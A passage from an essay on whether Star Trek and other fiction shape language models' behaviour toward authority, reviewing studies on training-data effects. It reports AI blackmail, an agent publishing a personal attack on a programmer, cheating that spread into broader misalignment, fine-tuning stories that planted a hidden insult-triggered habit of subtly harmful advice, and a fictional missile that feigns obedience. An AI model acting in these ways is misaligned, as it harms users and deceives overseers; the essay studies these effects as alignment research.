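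Anthropic reports a similar result for two open models from the Qwen family. Training on documents explaining a set of rules, followed by examples of obeying them, cut misbehaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to these reductions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related case in which a model that learned to cheat on its tasks also became misaligned in other ways, until documents broke the association between cheating and being bad.

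Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't know what makes the stories work, and any stories about a kind AI might have the same effect. They also didn't test whether removing science fiction from a model's training would stop the blackmail, so science fiction's role remains a plausible guess. The problem isn't solved, and in summer 2026 Anthropic (2026) was still looking for such failures in models from six companies. It cites a real case in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

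### Which character does the model copy?

What a model learns from a *Star Trek* episode depends on whether it imitates the ship's computer or the human characters. The best evidence is in *Story Imprinting* (2026), which fine-tuned models (trained finished models a little further) on short stories with only human characters. The assistants picked up the characters' habits anyway.

In one experiment, a character in the training stories gives good advice until someone insults him, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. Only 100 of the 6,000 stories showed this change. After training on the stories, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. The conversations covered situations that weren't in the stories.

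Habits also transferred to the model when nobody in the story mentioned them. In some stories, a character helps with spreadsheets while his body language suggests that he hates them. A model fine-tuned on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional one 16 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model fine-tuned on neutral stories.

The researchers then gave two kinds of characters different habits and checked which habit the assistant adopted. When someone told them not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows, or the other way round. The assistant was more likely to copy the characters who resembled it, adopting the helpful characters' habit about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10 percent.

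The ship's computer arguably resembles an assistant because it is polite and answers questions, but the officers arguably resemble one too. When both kinds of characters were polite and one asked for help while the other gave it, the gap shrank to about 30 percent for the helper and 20 percent for the person asking. Picard asking the computer a question could therefore influence a model nearly as much as the computer answering him. The best match is probably Data, who is polite and artificial, explains himself at length, and obeys orders while advising his captain.

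Characters who owned a cup or sweatshirt from an elite university passed on their habits at a rate of 49.6 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for otherwise identical characters from less famous universities. This would favour Starfleet officers if Starfleet Academy counts as an elite university, which is unknown.

### The Star Trek prompt

*Star Trek* also turns up in an older experiment about arithmetic. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) compared encouraging, handwritten system messages with messages that a model wrote for itself through an automatic search. For one set of 50 school mathematics problems, Llama2-70B wrote a message asking "Command" to plot a course through turbulence and find the source of an anomaly. The model's answers were to begin with a captain's log entry.

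Battle and Gollapudi conclude that an affinity for *Star Trek* can improve the model's mathematical reasoning. Their own figures make this doubtful.

| System message | Problems used for the search | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| *Star Trek* message | 33 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Best handwritten message | 22 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| No message | Not reported | 30 of 50 |

The *Star Trek* message beat the best handwritten one by three problems out of 100 when the two sets are combined, but the search had chosen it for doing well on the first set. On the 50 new problems, the model solved four fewer with it than with no message, a difference that could easily be luck. With 100 problems, the search produced a different story, in which the life of a president's adviser depends on the answer.

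The experiment is better evidence that Llama2 had absorbed the style of the series, since nobody had asked it to write about starships. The model was also supposed to answer as the captain, not as the ship's computer. The result has no bearing on whether the model obeys orders, and the effect on one 2023 model's arithmetic may not exist in later models.

### Does the ship's computer teach blind obedience?

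On most *Star Trek* ships, the computer carries out any order that comes with the right voice or code, and the officers have to judge whether the order is right. In "Conundrum", Picard refuses to destroy the Lysian headquarters, though the computer would have fired the weapons. A language model that took the computer as its example could learn that a valid credential is enough reason to carry out any order.

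The habit is also the kind that transferred in *Story Imprinting*, with a trigger (a correct code) and a fixed response (compliance). No one has to state it, just as no one had to state the dislike of spreadsheets. So the worry is plausible, but there are several good replies to it.

The Star Trek computer is barely a character. Axtell found that the crew's exchanges with it are nearly all brief and functional, and a model learns little about anyone's values from a line like "Deck Five". The helpers in *Story Imprinting*, by contrast, are at the centre of every story.

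Fans also write about the computer mostly when it fails, as it does in "Brothers". A model may learn more from this commentary than from the scenes, since Tice and colleagues found that documents explaining an AI's choice worked better than long stories. However, the fans mostly ask for better proof of identity, and few complain that the computer doesn't question the real Picard. A model would therefore learn much more about authentication than about judgment from their criticism.

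The strongest reply is that these stories make up very little of a model's training text. At around 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) per line, the roughly 69,000 lines of dialogue in *The Next Generation* come to about a million tokens. Tice and colleagues pretrained each model on about 500,000 times as much text, and the synthetic documents they added came to about 5,000 times as much. Even if fans have written a thousand times as much as the characters speak, the total would be a fifth of the synthetic text, and very little of it would be about command codes.

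The influence of stories on a model doesn't depend only on their quantity. The 100 sabotage stories in *Story Imprinting* contained at most about 100,000 words, less than the dialogue of *Star Trek*, but they came together at the end of training. *Star Trek* is scattered through pretraining, and later training on the instruction hierarchy directly addresses whose orders to follow. If a model today obeys a stranger too readily, its training to please users is a much more likely cause than *Star Trek*.

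It seems more reasonable to worry that a model could learn to resist commands, because the computers with enough personality to imitate are mostly the ones that resist, such as the M-5, the missile in "Dreadnought" and Zora. A friendly manner makes a character more influential, so the polite missile, which only pretends to obey, could be a worse example than the M-5. Zora is also friendly, but she refuses openly. A model that imitated Zora would be much safer than one that imitated the missile, but the evidence doesn't indicate which is more likely.

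None of these experiments isolates the effect of *Star Trek*. Tice and colleagues' filter probably removed some discussion of the M-5 and HAL, but it also removed most other writing about AI. No published experiment appears to have removed, added or rewritten only these stories, so any claim about their effect on a real model is an inference from studies of other text.

### What a better story would show

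This sketch is also inference, and nobody has tested it. To teach a model good habits about authority, an episode would need to make the ship's computer a real character, helpful and courteous, since those are the characters an assistant copies. The computer would also need to think aloud, or a narrator would need to explain its reasons, because models seem to learn more from actions with reasons than from actions alone. Existing episodes contain rough versions of four useful habits.

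| Habit | Closest existing scene | What the new story would add |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | The computer asks Riker whether he concurs with the self-destruct order | The computer explains why this order needs a second person and an order for tea doesn't |
| Refusing | Zora withholds the coordinates from Burnham | She reviews the crew's record first, and keeps doing the rest of her work |
| Reporting | Zora tells Stamets that something feels wrong | She tells him at once, and tells someone else if he might be involved |
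| Staying correctable | Zora offers the crew a device that can erase her | The crew keeps a milder way to overrule her, and she accepts its use while still disagreeing |

"Brothers" would be easy to rewrite this way. When an impostor uses Picard's voice to order the computer to ignore everyone off the bridge, it would decline and tell Riker, Picard and the impostor that it had done so. If Riker and the real Picard then ordered it to shut down a system it thought was healthy, it would object once and comply.

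The computer should still do what people ask for most of the story. In *Story Imprinting*, thousands of benign stories surrounded the harmful ones, and the model learned to misbehave only after an insult. Stories in which the computer refuses every order might produce an assistant that does the same. The computer should also be wrong sometimes. If its suspicions always prove correct, a model could learn to assume, as the missile does, that its own suspicions are always correct.

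The writer would have to give up some of the best scenes in the series. Riker's fake surrender in "Rascals" and Data's deception of the Borg Queen are heroic, but both characters pretend to help someone they are working against, as do the helpers who turn on rude users. A model can't reliably tell a Ferengi raider from a customer in a bad mood, so it might learn from Riker to sabotage people it dislikes. The computer in the new story should refuse openly, even when a trick would work.

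A fair test would start with four copies of one partly trained model. One copy would train further on ordinary *Star Trek* text, one on the rewritten stories, one on essays explaining the same four habits, and one on the same amount of unrelated fiction. The researchers would then give each copy the same post-training and test how it handles forged orders, harmful orders from a rightful source, and ordinary office requests unrelated to starships. They should count needless refusals as carefully as wrongful obedience. The essays might well work better than the stories, as the documents did for Tice and colleagues.
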